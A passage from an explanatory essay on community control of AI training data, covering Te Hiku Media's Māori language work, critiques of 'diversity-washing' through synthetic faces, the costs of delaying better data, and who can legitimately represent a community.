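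This kind of control is expensive. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes seven years of government funding for Papa Reo, Te Hiku's project to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools. Scoop lists Cambridge University's Speech Group and the technology company Mozilla among the project's partners. Few language communities have an archive that goes back to 1990, engineers on staff and government funding.

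### The dispute over diversity-washing

Critics of diversity-washing think companies often add more kinds of people to a dataset without giving them any more say. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, use the term for artificial data that appears to answer valid criticism of a dataset but does so only superficially. One of them had used software to create artificial faces for testing face recognition. The software produced equal numbers of women and men, but it had no options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women.

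They also criticise Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which contains 100,000 artificial faces based on scans of 511 real people. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and other groups had even fewer. Each scan produced almost 200 faces on average, so counting faces greatly overstates how many people the dataset represents.

Besides poor variety, Whitney and Norman object that invented faces could weaken the enforcement of consent. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on data they collected deceptively, often because people hadn't properly consented. If a company invents the faces, the regulator may have no missing consent to act on. Whitney and Norman also fear that such data will make face recognition look legitimate while moving power further from the people it harms.

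Cunningham and colleagues extend the criticism to any inclusion effort that hides unequal power or bypasses a community's consent. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, makes a related argument about real data. She warns in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) that if Māori keep giving data to organisations that "don't care about us", its value will leave their communities.

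The best reply is that delay harms the people a product serves badly. Suppose 10,000 people in group B each make five requests a day to the invented speech recogniser, and new recordings would cut its error rate for them from 35% to 15%. Each person would have, on average, one fewer failed request a day. If the company waited six months to set up a community board before using the recordings, the group would have about 1.8 million more failed requests. Most people in the group might well prefer to have the better recogniser now and the board later.

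Real systems have done worse than misunderstand people. Cunningham and colleagues cite a tool for detecting abusive comments that gave unduly high abuse scores to tweets in African American English. If a website deletes comments based on those scores, better data would keep some speakers from being silenced, whether or not they had helped to govern the data.

This reply is convincing for products that people choose to use. It is weaker for face recognition, where greater accuracy may prevent a wrongful arrest but also helps the police track people who never wanted the system. It also assumes that a company can tell without the community's help whether its product has improved. An engineer who doesn't sign, for example, is unlikely to notice when AI gets signs wrong. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reports that New Zealand's sign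 language board wants more Deaf people involved in new technology. Its chair, Catherine Greenwood, warned that such mistakes could have serious consequences in hospitals and courts.

A company should improve poor coverage without waiting for a perfect system of shared control, provided that the people recorded have agreed and someone who knows the language checks the result. It can honestly advertise a lower error rate, but presenting that rate as evidence that the community approved of the product would be diversity-washing. Using artificial data isn't always a sign of diversity-washing, as Te Hiku's use of it shows.

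### Who speaks for a community

Community control can move power from a company to a few well-connected members of the community. In the organisation for people with dwarfism, families with a long history of membership have more influence, and places on the conference committee depend on "who knows who". That committee moved members' registration data to a website that the elected board couldn't access. At all three organisations in the disability study, the project lead made the final decisions about the dataset, and one of the three leads didn't belong to the disability community concerned.

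Members may also want different things. The dwarfism licence bans medical research, which will please people who reject the idea that they need a cure, but perhaps not someone who wants better treatment for back pain. The ban covers only the organisation's 400 photographs, so that person can still give their own pictures to a medical study. A veto over all data about people with dwarfism would be much harder to justify.

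Tribes also face the question of who represents their members. Discussion of Māori data rights has focused more on Māori as a whole and on tribes than on the smaller kinship groups through which many people are connected to their land. About 84% of members of Te Hiku's five tribes live outside the far north. An organisation can reduce these problems by publishing how it chooses representatives, limiting their terms and recording minority opinions. Individuals should also keep the right to withdraw their own recordings, even if the majority wants to share them.

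Representatives need time as well as authority. In the disability study, the interview, class and licence session took each lead about four hours, not counting the time spent collecting 400 photographs and explaining the project to members. Enforcing the licence could take far longer, and the leads didn't know who would do it. A company that wants a community's advice should pay for this work, including the hours representatives spend consulting other members. But a board that depends on the company's money may hesitate to refuse the company's requests. Paying a fixed sum in advance, whatever the board decides, would reduce that pressure.

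Community control is also difficult to extend to the largest datasets. If each organisation supplied 400 photographs, it would take 2.5 million organisations to collect a billion images. Communities can more realistically govern the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt or test a model, where a few hundred hours of the right speech can make a visible difference. Much of the text used in pretraining comes from people who share a website or a language but have no organisation to negotiate for them. They can sometimes protest together. According to Ajmani and colleagues, Reddit's moderators made more than 8,000 forums private over Reddit's data arrangements with AI firms. Such protests can embarrass a company, but unless they lead to an agreement, the company still decides who gets the data.
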